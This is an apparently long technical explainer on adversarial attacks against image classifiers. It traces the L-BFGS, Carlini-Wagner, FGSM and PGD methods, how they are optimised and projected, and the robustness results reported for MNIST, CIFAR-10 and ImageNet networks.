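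They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear and a convolutional one for MNIST, and OverFeat. They then added random noise to each image, 100 times at each of several strengths, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Only noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation returned all the adversarial images to their correct classes. Adversarial examples therefore occupy sizeable regions, though the regions around the unaltered images were even more stable.

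Tabacof and Valle also found the linear MNIST classifier no easier to fool than the convolutional one. They took this as a sign that linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed as the cause of adversarial examples, may not fully explain them, but a comparison of two classifiers on one dataset is weak evidence for that.

### Why the method fell out of use

The attack takes a lot of computation because it nests one search inside another. A run of 150 iterations takes at least 300 queries, so trying 15 weights can take 4,500 queries for a single image and target. Rejected line-search steps add more queries, and the method handles batches of images poorly.

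Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compared the 2013 attack with their own, which approximates the network by a linear function at each step and needs no penalty weight. They reported the average L2 size of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, and the time per image on a 2015 laptop:

| Network | DeepFool: distance | DeepFool: time | 2013 attack: distance | 2013 attack: time |
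|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.11 s | 0.25 | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.05 s | 0.12 | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 1.1 s | 0.024 | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.22 s | 0.039 | over 7 s |

DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast as the 2013 attack on all four networks and found perturbations 4% to 23% smaller. The difference in size partly reflects the task, since DeepFool accepts any wrong class and the 2013 attack aims at one, but the difference in speed is too large to explain that way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave no figures for the 2013 attack on the two ImageNet networks in the study.

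The 2013 attack still found smaller perturbations than the alternative requiring the least computation, a single step of fixed size along the sign of the gradient. In the same comparison, that method needed perturbations three to five times as large.

Bastani and colleagues found a much bigger weakness, which is that the attack misses many nearby adversarial examples. They ran Tabacof and Valle's tool on a LeNet classifier for MNIST, and it found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 20/255 for 1.32% of the test images. Their own method, which solves a linear program in the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, found one for 7.15%. Both took about 1.5 seconds per image. Some of the difference in success rate may come from the norm, because Szegedy and colleagues designed their attack to minimise L2 distance.

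Bastani and colleagues then trained the classifier further on adversarial examples from L-BFGS-B. After two rounds, the share of images for which L-BFGS-B found adversarial examples had fallen by a quarter, to 0.99%. The linear-programming method still found them for 6.97% of images, almost as many as before, so the network had mostly become resistant to L-BFGS-B alone.

### Which libraries still include it

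L-BFGS was once a standard part of attack software. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes it before any other attack. *Foolbox* (2017), which presents another widely used library, includes it along with an attack based on SLSQP, a general-purpose optimiser. Because SLSQP accepts nonlinear constraints, it can impose the misclassification condition directly and needs no search over c.

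An older list of Foolbox's attacks includes both, but they are missing from the current one. In between, the developers rewrote the library from scratch for version 3 and added proper support for batches, which may be why they left L-BFGS out.

MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019) cites Tabacof and Valle but implements the attack differently. It processes images one at a time and doubles the weight until the attack succeeds, but it never bisects, so it can return a larger perturbation than necessary. It also gives SciPy's L-BFGS-B the gradient of the cross-entropy without the distance term or the weight, so the gradient doesn't match the function being minimised. Because of these differences, a poor result from this code would be weak evidence against the 2013 method.

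For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors, allowing each 2,000 queries per image. They did not test the L-BFGS attack, so their results cannot show how it compares with newer attacks given the same number of queries.

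## Replacing L-BFGS-B with Adam: the Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty method of the 2013 attack but changed the misclassification term, the optimiser and the method of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Their optimiser was Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), a gradient method for training neural networks.

Unlike L-BFGS-B, Adam has no built-in bounds or line search. It takes a step of roughly preset length without checking the result, and the step can leave the box. But every iteration takes exactly two queries, and because Adam updates each pixel separately, the images in a batch don't affect one another.

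### Keeping pixels in range without a bounded optimiser

The simplest substitute is to clip the image after each step, rather than only once at the end, which failed in the two-pixel example. With this clipping, a weight of 0.4 and a step size of 0.25, plain gradient descent reaches the same answer as L-BFGS-B. The first pixel stops at 0 in the first iteration, while the second keeps darkening from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.45, 0.425 and eventually 0.4.

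Carlini and Wagner expected clipping to work poorly with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. Clipping changes the image but leaves the momentum as it was. Suppose each step is 0.9 times the previous step plus a new gradient step, and a constant gradient has pushed a pixel against 0 for long enough that the momentum has built up to ten times a single gradient step. If the gradient then reverses, the pixel stays at 0 for six iterations and moves on the seventh, whereas without momentum it would move on the first.

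The clipping can also go inside the objective. The optimiser then works with unclipped values, and the attack computes the objective from a clipped copy. If a pixel's unclipped value is −0.1, a small change to it leaves the clipped copy at 0, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. The pixel is stuck in a flat region, even if brightening it would later help. (If the attack measures distance from the unclipped values, the distance term still pulls the pixel back.)

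The third method, a change of variables, removes the box altogether. The attack optimises a new variable w for each pixel and computes the image from it:

x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1)

Since tanh w always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel. The drawback is that pixels move slowly near the ends of the range. For a pixel with current value p, the slope is

dp/dw = ½(1 − tanh² w) = 2p(1 − p)

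The slope is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel at 0.5, 0.18 at 0.1 and 0.0198 at 0.01. At exactly 0 or 1 the slope is zero and w is infinite, so an attack cannot start there. In *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) avoids this by shrinking the image very slightly towards mid-grey before computing w. A black pixel then starts at w ≈ −7.6.

### Adam's update

For each variable, Adam keeps a running average u of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. (Kingma and Ba call the first average m, which here stands for the margin.) In iteration k the averages become

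u_k = β₁u_{k−1} + (1 − β₁)g_k

v_k = β₂v_{k−1} + (1 − β₂)g_k²

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small, so Adam corrects them:

û_k = u_k / (1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂_k = v_k / (1 − β₂ᵏ)

It then moves the variable:

w_k = w_{k−1} − α·û_k / (√v̂_k + 10⁻⁸)

Here α is the step size, often called the learning rate, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero.

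In the first iteration û is g and √v̂ is |g|, so every variable moves by α, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradient stays the same, the variable keeps moving by α per iteration. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, û shrinks to about 0.05 while v̂ stays at 1, and the steps fall to about 5% of α. Kingma and Ba show that α is roughly an upper limit on the step. The largest exception is a variable whose gradient has been zero until now, which can move by about 3.2α with the usual settings.

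Many fixed-budget attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that this is the same kind of scaling without past gradients, because dividing the current gradient by the square root of its own square leaves only its sign.

Adam suits the change of variables because it ignores the scale of the gradient. In plain gradient descent the slope counts twice, since the chain rule multiplies the gradient by it and the step in w is multiplied by it again on the way back to the pixel. With Adam it counts only once. The table gives the approximate movement of a pixel in one step, with α = 0.01 and a loss that changes at a rate of 1 per unit of pixel value:

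| Pixel value | w | Slope | Movement, plain gradient descent | Movement, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.18 | 0.00032 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.0198 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |

Between 0.5 and 0.01, the movement shrinks about 640-fold with plain gradient descent and 25-fold with Adam.

Even with Adam, a black pixel takes a long time to change. It starts at w ≈ −7.6 and must reach w ≈ −3.1 before it is half a step brighter on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change that survives rounding. At α = 0.01, that takes about 450 iterations. A run of 10,000 iterations is more than long enough, but a run of 100 would leave the black background of a handwritten digit unchanged. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) limited the attack to 100 iterations in total and raised α on MNIST to 0.1 for a single run of 100 and to 0.5 for runs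 of 20. At those values, the same change takes about 45 and 9 iterations.

### Which choices mattered

Carlini and Wagner compared plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found solutions of equal quality, but Adam converged much faster. They gave no figures for the difference in speed.

The comparison did not include L-BFGS-B, so it does not show that Adam finds smaller perturbations than L-BFGS-B would with the same objective. Another of Carlini and Wagner's experiments suggests that much of the improvement came from the objective. L-BFGS with cross-entropy failed on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, but it no longer failed when they used their new misclassification term instead.

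They also tested each way of handling the box with seven misclassification terms, on 1,000 MNIST examples. With the term they went on to use, which compares logits, every attack succeeded. The average L2 distances were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

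The distances from the change of variables and from clipping after each step differed by less than 3%. Clipping inside the objective was 12% to 27% worse than the better of the other two, which fits the problem of flat regions. The choice of misclassification term had a much larger effect, changing the distance by up to a factor of three. The choice among the three methods mattered more with weaker misclassification terms. With one that compares probabilities instead of logits, the success rate for random targets was 44% with the change of variables, 63% with clipping inside the objective and 74% with clipping after each step.

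Clipping after each step gave the smallest distances for random and hard targets, even though Adam's momentum should have made it work poorly. The number of iterations may explain this, since a pixel leaving its bound six iterations late makes very little difference in a run of 10,000.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues made a second comparison in *EAD*. They solved the same L2 problem on MNIST with FISTA, a gradient method that uses a different kind of momentum, and clipped after each step. With 1,000 iterations per weight, the average distance for random targets was 1.953, compared with 1.972 for Adam with the change of variables.

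The two approaches gave different results when Chen and colleagues added an L1 term to the objective to encourage perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged. As they raised its weight from 0 to 0.01, the average L1 distance fell from 22.6 to 13.6 with FISTA, but only from 22.5 to 22.3 with Adam and the change of variables. The L1 norm has a kink wherever a pixel is unchanged, which FISTA handles explicitly by resetting small changes to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the change of variables, but they had also changed the optimiser, so their experiment cannot show which was responsible.

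### The complete L2 attack

For a target class t, the attack of Carlini and Wagner searches for the w that solves

minimise ‖½(tanh w + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh w + 1))

where the misclassification term is

f(x′) = max(max z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ), with the inner maximum over all i ≠ t

The term falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is higher by κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results, so the term stops falling at the decision boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the untargeted version replaces f with max(m, −κ). Setting κ = 0.1 moves the nearest solution from (0, 0.3) to (0, 0.2) and increases the distance from 0.316 to 0.412. High-confidence examples are useful for testing whether an attack made on one model also works on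 another.

The best value of c is usually the smallest one that succeeds. Larger weights did no harm in the two-pixel example, but on MNIST they increased the distance. The attack on MNIST rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the misclassification term dominate the first steps, which leads the optimiser to a worse solution. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

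To find c, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations in each. For one image, one target and one starting point, that is 200,000 iterations, or 400,000 queries, about 90 times the 4,500 queries estimated above for the 2013 attack. Most of these iterations were a precaution, since they measured that Adam got to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases.

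Because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, the attack also runs from several random starting points. It draws them from a ball centred on the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Zhang and colleagues describe how the image repeatedly crosses the decision boundary, because the distance term moves it back towards the original once the misclassification term's gradient falls to zero. The attack may therefore have failed at the last iteration. Carlini's code keeps the closest successful image from any iteration of any round.

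That code also differs from the paper. By default it runs 9 rounds instead of 20, starting at c = 0.001, multiplying c by ten until the attack succeeds, and then bisecting. It uses no random starts and begins every round from the original image, with Adam's running averages reset. Chen and colleagues ran 9 rounds of 1,000 iterations each. "The C&W attack" in a results table can therefore involve anywhere from 9,000 to 200,000 iterations, not counting restarts.

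Carlini and Wagner had to adapt the method for other norms. The gradient of the L∞ norm acts only on the pixel with the largest change. Reducing that change lets another pixel's become the largest, and the optimiser goes back and forth between them. Their L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all changes are below it. Their L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing pixels that contribute little, until the L2 attack fails.

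Carlini and Wagner's L2 perturbations were much smaller than those from their own reimplementation of DeepFool, averaging 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) used the Foolbox version of DeepFool and reported a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10, 0.154 against 0.180. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the smaller perturbations, at 0.380 against 0.469 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. Part of the original gap may have come from the DeepFool implementation.

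### Rounding to valid pixel values

Ordinary image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser treats it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each pixel to the nearest whole number.

Rounding can undo an attack that ends exactly on the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the nearest adversarial example is (0, 0.3), and 0.3 × 255 = 76.5. Rounding the second pixel down to 76 gives a margin of −0.002 and the model is still wrong, but rounding it up to 77 gives a margin of +0.002 and the model is right again. When rounding undoes an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments, and they report success rates for the rounded images.

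Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding error, which was reasonable for large perturbations. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, a pixel can move by 25 levels, and an error of half a level rarely matters. But an L2 distance of 0.32, spread evenly over a 299-by-299 colour image, would change each pixel by only 0.16 levels, and rounding would erase the change.

An optimiser can compensate for rounding that happens during the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own minimum-norm attack on ImageNet, using 100 iterations. Rounding in every iteration instead of only at the end reduced the average distance from 1.43 to 0.32, and adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding reduced it further, to 0.28. The attack succeeded on every image in all three cases. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) keeps rounding as a separate stage but treats it as its own optimisation problem, considering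 more than one possible whole-number value for each pixel.

### Generous and tight budgets

With 10,000 iterations for each weight, even a slow optimiser has time to converge, so the equal quality of the three optimisers says little about short runs. Rony and colleagues measured what happens to the Carlini and Wagner attack when iterations are scarce. They gave it 100 iterations, either all at one weight or split over four, and retuned the learning rate and starting weight for each dataset. The table gives average L2 distances for untargeted attacks:

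| Dataset | 1 weight, 100 iterations | 4 weights, 25 iterations each | 9 weights, up to 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.173 | 0.192 | 0.154 |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.47 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a single run of 100 iterations gave distances only 12% to 14% larger than the full attack's. On ImageNet, the single run's distances were more than twice as large. But the full attack took over 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, while the single run took under five minutes.

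The average distances cover only successful attacks, which can make a short run look better than it is. For the hardest targets on MNIST, the single run averaged 2.61, close to the full attack's 2.54. But it succeeded on only 31.7% of the images, presumably the easier ones, while the full attack succeeded on all. Splitting the 100 iterations over four weights raised the success rate to 69.9%, with an average distance of 5.01. No one weight suits every image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

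Short runs are also harder to compare between studies. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack for 100 iterations at one weight on Inception v3, the same ImageNet architecture that Rony and colleagues used, and got an average distance of 2.57, whereas Rony and colleagues got 0.99 with the same number of iterations and a single weight. Zhang and colleagues measured distances after rounding, but Rony and colleagues describe rounding only for their own attack. The studies also used different images and settings, so rounding may explain only part of the difference.

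Adam seems to matter less in fixed-budget attacks, which have no weight to search for. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compares Adam with sign steps on three CIFAR-10 models and three defended ImageNet models, and finds no significant gain from Adam after 100 iterations.

With very few iterations, it matters whether the optimiser rescales the gradient at all. In a seven-iteration L∞ test in *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), sign steps moved 86.9% of pixels to the limit of the perturbation budget, while raw gradient steps moved 59.1% there and left many others at their starting values, even though the step size was tuned separately for each method. Adam, like the sign step, moves pixels with small gradients nearly as far as the rest, which may be why the two perform alike.

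## Projected gradient descent, step by step

In the fixed-budget problem, an attack only has to raise the loss without leaving the allowed set. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, it doesn't need to search for a weight that balances distance against error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alternates between taking a step that raises the loss and projecting the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the allowed set.

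### The steepest step in each norm

Over a short distance the loss is almost linear, so a step s changes it by about gᵀs, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The steepest step is the one that raises this estimate the most among all steps of a given size α:

maximise gᵀs subject to ‖s‖ₚ ≤ α

The solution depends on the norm.

- **L∞**: Each pixel can move by α whatever the others do, so each moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The step is s = α·sign(g), and the estimated gain is α‖g‖₁.
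- **L2**: The product gᵀs is largest when s points along g. The step is s = αg/‖g‖₂, and the gain is α‖g‖₂.
- **L1**: The pixels share a total of α. Each unit spent on pixel i gains |gᵢ|, so the whole amount goes to the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. The gain is α‖g‖∞.

The gains use the same dual norms as the distance formula for linear models. In the two-pixel example the margin's gradient is (2, 1), so the loss rises fastest towards (−2, −1). A step of size 0.1 from the original image has these effects:

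| Norm | Step | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| L2 | (−0.089, −0.045) | 0.224 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 |

Changing one pixel value at a time is too slow for a real image, so L1 attacks spread each step equally over the k values with the largest gradients. SLIDE, an L1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, uses the top 1%, which is 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The sign, normalised-gradient and top-k steps are still in use, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to attack its networks.

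The top-k step began as a practical shortcut, but *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) partly justified it. No pixel can change by more than its distance to the bound it is moving towards, so an L1 budget of 12 cannot all go to one pixel. The steepest valid perturbation moves the pixel with the largest gradient to its bound, then the pixel with the next largest, until the budget runs out. For a random image and a random gradient, this changes 24.7 pixels on average, which is close to 12/0.5 = 24 because a random pixel is on average 0.5 from its bound.

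### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, spends the whole L∞ budget on one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM is exact for a linear two-class model, even if the attacker clips the result to the valid pixel range. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.3, the sign step gives (−0.2, 0.3) and clipping gives (0, 0.3), the nearest L∞ adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images at the same ε.

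In a nonlinear network, the gradient at the original image can point the wrong way further out. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + α·sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" measured pixels from 0 to 255, moved each by 1 per iteration, and set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 16, the attack therefore takes 20 iterations, or 40 queries.

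They compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budget, 2, but larger budgets barely reduced it further until about 32. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, likewise reports FGSM error rates on ImageNet of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. The iterative method did better than FGSM below a budget of 48 and then stopped improving. FGSM did better at very large budgets, but these also made the images unrecognisable to people.

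Mądry and colleagues give an example of how misleading it can be to test a classifier only with a one-step attack. An earlier study tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

Their own attack adds a random starting point:

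1. Draw a perturbation δ uniformly from the L∞ ball of radius ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take the steepest step of size α.
4. Project onto the ball and the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

A random start lets each run follow a different path instead of repeating the same one, so the attacker can run the procedure several times and count the image as robust only if every run fails. The random start has a small drawback in short runs. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at one edge of its range can't reach the other, which is 16/255 away, because 7 steps cover only 14/255.

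### One procedure under several names

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss when used as an attack. Mądry and colleagues describe it as gradient descent "on the negative loss function", which is the same as gradient ascent on the loss, and some papers call it "projected gradient ascent". The attack usually takes the steepest step for its norm, whereas the textbook method, as Tao and colleagues point out, adds a multiple of the raw gradient.

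Kurakin and colleagues call their procedure the "basic iterative method", or BIM. Carlini and Wagner call it "iterative gradient sign", and others use "iterative FGSM" or "I-FGSM". Mądry and colleagues treat the multi-step version of FGSM as essentially PGD.

Papers disagree on how I-FGSM and PGD differ. According to Tao and colleagues, I-FGSM starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T without clipping, while PGD clips and starts at random. Yet the method of Kurakin and colleagues does clip, and its steps add up to more than ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use "PGD-attack" whether the attack starts at the original image or at a random point.

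The differences are small but can affect results. With steps of ε/T, a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if it moves in the same direction at every step. One reversal in ten steps leaves it at 0.8ε. Carlini and Wagner's text describes the method correctly, but their printed formula clips each step to ε instead of clipping the accumulated perturbation, apparently by mistake. With the formula as printed, a step smaller than ε would pass through unchanged, and nothing would keep the total within the budget. A reader who finds "BIM" or "PGD" in a results table still needs to know the starting point, the step size and the number of iterations.

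Wiyatno and colleagues list a one-step variant called "fast gradient value", which uses the raw gradient. The 2018 survey describes another, "fast gradient L2", which divides the gradient by its L2 norm.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box

Write u for the perturbation after a step and before projection. If pixel values had no limits, the projection onto each ball would be simple:

- **L∞**: Clip every component of u to the range from −ε to ε.
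- **L2**: If u is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖u‖₂.
- **L1**: If the absolute changes add up to more than ε, reduce each of them by the same amount λ, stopping at zero. Choose λ so that the remaining changes add up to ε.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the usual way to find λ. The algorithm sorts the absolute changes from largest to smallest. For each j, it adds up the first j changes, subtracts ε and divides by j. It then sets λ to the quotient for the largest j at which the j-th change exceeds its quotient. For changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 and a budget of ε = 0.6, the quotients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.083. The third change is below its quotient but the second is not, so λ = 0.1 and the projected changes are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

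Because the image must also stay within the box, early attacks projected onto the ball first and then clipped to the box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* calls this a "lazy" projection and proves that it is exact for L∞. Under L∞, both constraints apply to each pixel separately. The ball allows pixel i the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and the box allows it 0 to 1. These ranges overlap, so clipping to one and then the other, in either order, gives the same result as clipping to the overlap.

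An L2 or L1 ball limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels. If u would push a pixel below 0, the ball projection includes that impossible change in the total and shrinks the changes to the other pixels to compensate. Clipping then removes the impossible change but doesn't restore the others. The result is always a valid perturbation, but it may not be the nearest one to u and may be smaller than the ball allows. Clipping before projecting also gives a valid perturbation that is not, in general, the nearest.

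By the optimality conditions, the exact L2 projection of a perturbation u is clip(t·u), where clip keeps each pixel in the box and t is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the result has L2 norm at most ε. A short bisection finds t without querying the model. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives exact projections onto the box combined with L0, L1 and L2 balls.

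### The two-pixel example with an L2 budget

The nearest valid L2 adversarial example in the two-pixel example is (0, 0.3), at a distance of 0.316. An attack with a budget of 0.32 should therefore just succeed. The table shows PGD from the original image with a step size of 0.1, using each kind of projection:

| Iteration | Ball, then clip: δ | Margin | Exact projection: δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
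| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.500 | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (−0.089, −0.045) | 0.276 | (−0.089, −0.045) | 0.276 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.089) | 0.211 | (−0.1, −0.089) | 0.211 |
| 5 | (−0.1, −0.224) | 0.076 | (−0.1, −0.224) | 0.076 |
| 6 | (−0.1, −0.261) | 0.039 | (−0.1, −0.268) | 0.032 |
| 7 | (−0.1, −0.272) | 0.028 | (−0.1, −0.304) | −0.004 |
| 10 | (−0.1, −0.275) | 0.025 | (−0.1, −0.304) | −0.004 |

The first pixel reaches black in iteration 2, but every later gradient step still subtracts 0.089 from it. In iteration 6 the step leads to u = (−0.189, −0.268), which has length 0.328. The ball projection multiplies both components by 0.974, and clipping then cuts the first back to −0.1. The perturbation now has length 0.280, below the budget of 0.32.

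From then on, each step darkens the second pixel by 0.045, and the ball projection undoes more of this change each time. The attack stalls near δ = (−0.1, −0.275), where δ has length 0.293 and the margin is 0.025. More iterations don't help, and neither does a random start, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so the runs end at the same point. With the exact projection, the attack succeeds in iteration 7.

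If clipping comes first instead, the margin falls to 0.0004 in iteration 7 but then rises again, and the method stalls near (−0.087, −0.308) with a margin of 0.018.

A smaller step reduces the waste because the first pixel overshoots its bound by less. With a step size of 0.01, ball-then-clip succeeds in iteration 68 and settles near (−0.1, −0.301), where the margin is −0.001. It needs 136 queries to succeed, compared with 14 for the exact projection with the larger step. An evaluator who stopped at 50 iterations would record the image as robust.

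### The exact L1 method

Croce and Hein argue in *Mind the Box* that the box matters most for L1, because the usual L1 budget is so much larger than the usual L2 and L∞ budgets. Their exact projection changes the ordinary L1 projection in one place. Let rᵢ be the room pixel i has in the direction of uᵢ. The size of its projected change is

wᵢ = max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

If the changes fit within the budget at λ = 0, the projection uses that value. Otherwise it uses the λ at which the wᵢ add up to ε. The 2019 paper on min-max optimisation derived the form of this solution, and Croce and Hein later added an algorithm that finds λ by sorting. Its running time grows as d log d, the same as for projecting onto the ball alone.

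Suppose a step in the two-pixel example leads to u = (−0.3, −0.3) and the L1 budget is 0.4. The ball projection shrinks each change by 0.1, giving (−0.2, −0.2), and clipping then gives (−0.1, −0.2). This uses only 0.3 of the 0.4 budget, and the margin is still 0.1. The exact projection caps the size of the first change at 0.1 before counting it towards the budget. The sizes of the two changes then add up to exactly 0.4, so λ stays at zero and the result is (−0.1, −0.3), which is on the decision boundary.

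Croce and Hein proved that projecting exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the valid pixel range never gives a smaller L1 perturbation than projecting onto the ball and then clipping, and usually gives a larger one. In simulations where a step changed fewer than 50 pixels, projecting and then clipping left the perturbation far inside the ball, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. SLIDE changes 31 pixels per step, and switching it to the exact projection improved it slightly.

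The number of pixels changed per step also matters. SLIDE's default of 1% worked best on average for CIFAR-10, but the best value differed between networks. Croce and Hein's attack adjusts this number and the step size as it runs. It also starts with a budget larger than ε and shrinks it, using 3ε for the first 30% of iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%.

With 100 iterations, this attack gave a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. On the twelfth, a network known for gradients that are useless to an attacker, SLIDE gave an accuracy 8 points lower. The attack differs from SLIDE in several ways, so most of the gain may come from something other than the projection.

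### Many maxima with similar losses

Even with an exact projection, PGD could stop at a poor local maximum, because the loss has many of them. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the stopping point matters by running L∞ PGD from random starting points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They used both ordinary networks and networks they had trained on PGD's adversarial examples.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss over 20 PGD runs per image. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few iterations, and ended at similar values in every run. The paper also reports PGD runs from 100,000 starting points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses stayed close together, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones.

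Yet the runs had found different maxima. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some adversarial perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have found them.

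Similar losses don't guarantee the same robust accuracy, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to misclassify an image near the boundary. For the adversarially trained networks, Mądry and colleagues reported:

| Attack | Iterations | Restarts | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 1 | – | 50.0% |
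| PGD | 20 | 1 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, going from one run of 40 iterations to 20 runs of 100 raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7% and took 50 times as many queries.

### PGD as a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which promises security only against attackers with limited computing time. Their guarantee would hold only against attackers limited to gradients, but they thought this limit covered current practice, since first-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning.

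As support, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an attack on its networks that used PGD to maximise the Carlini and Wagner loss. The networks kept 94.0% accuracy on MNIST after 40 iterations and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30, so the attack did no better than PGD on cross-entropy. This test changes the objective more than the optimiser.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that its experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses, and showed only that such maxima would be hard for first-order methods to find. The restarts can't settle whether such maxima exist, because they all used PGD. If one starting point in a million led to a much better maximum, a set of 100,000 random restarts would miss it about 90% of the time.

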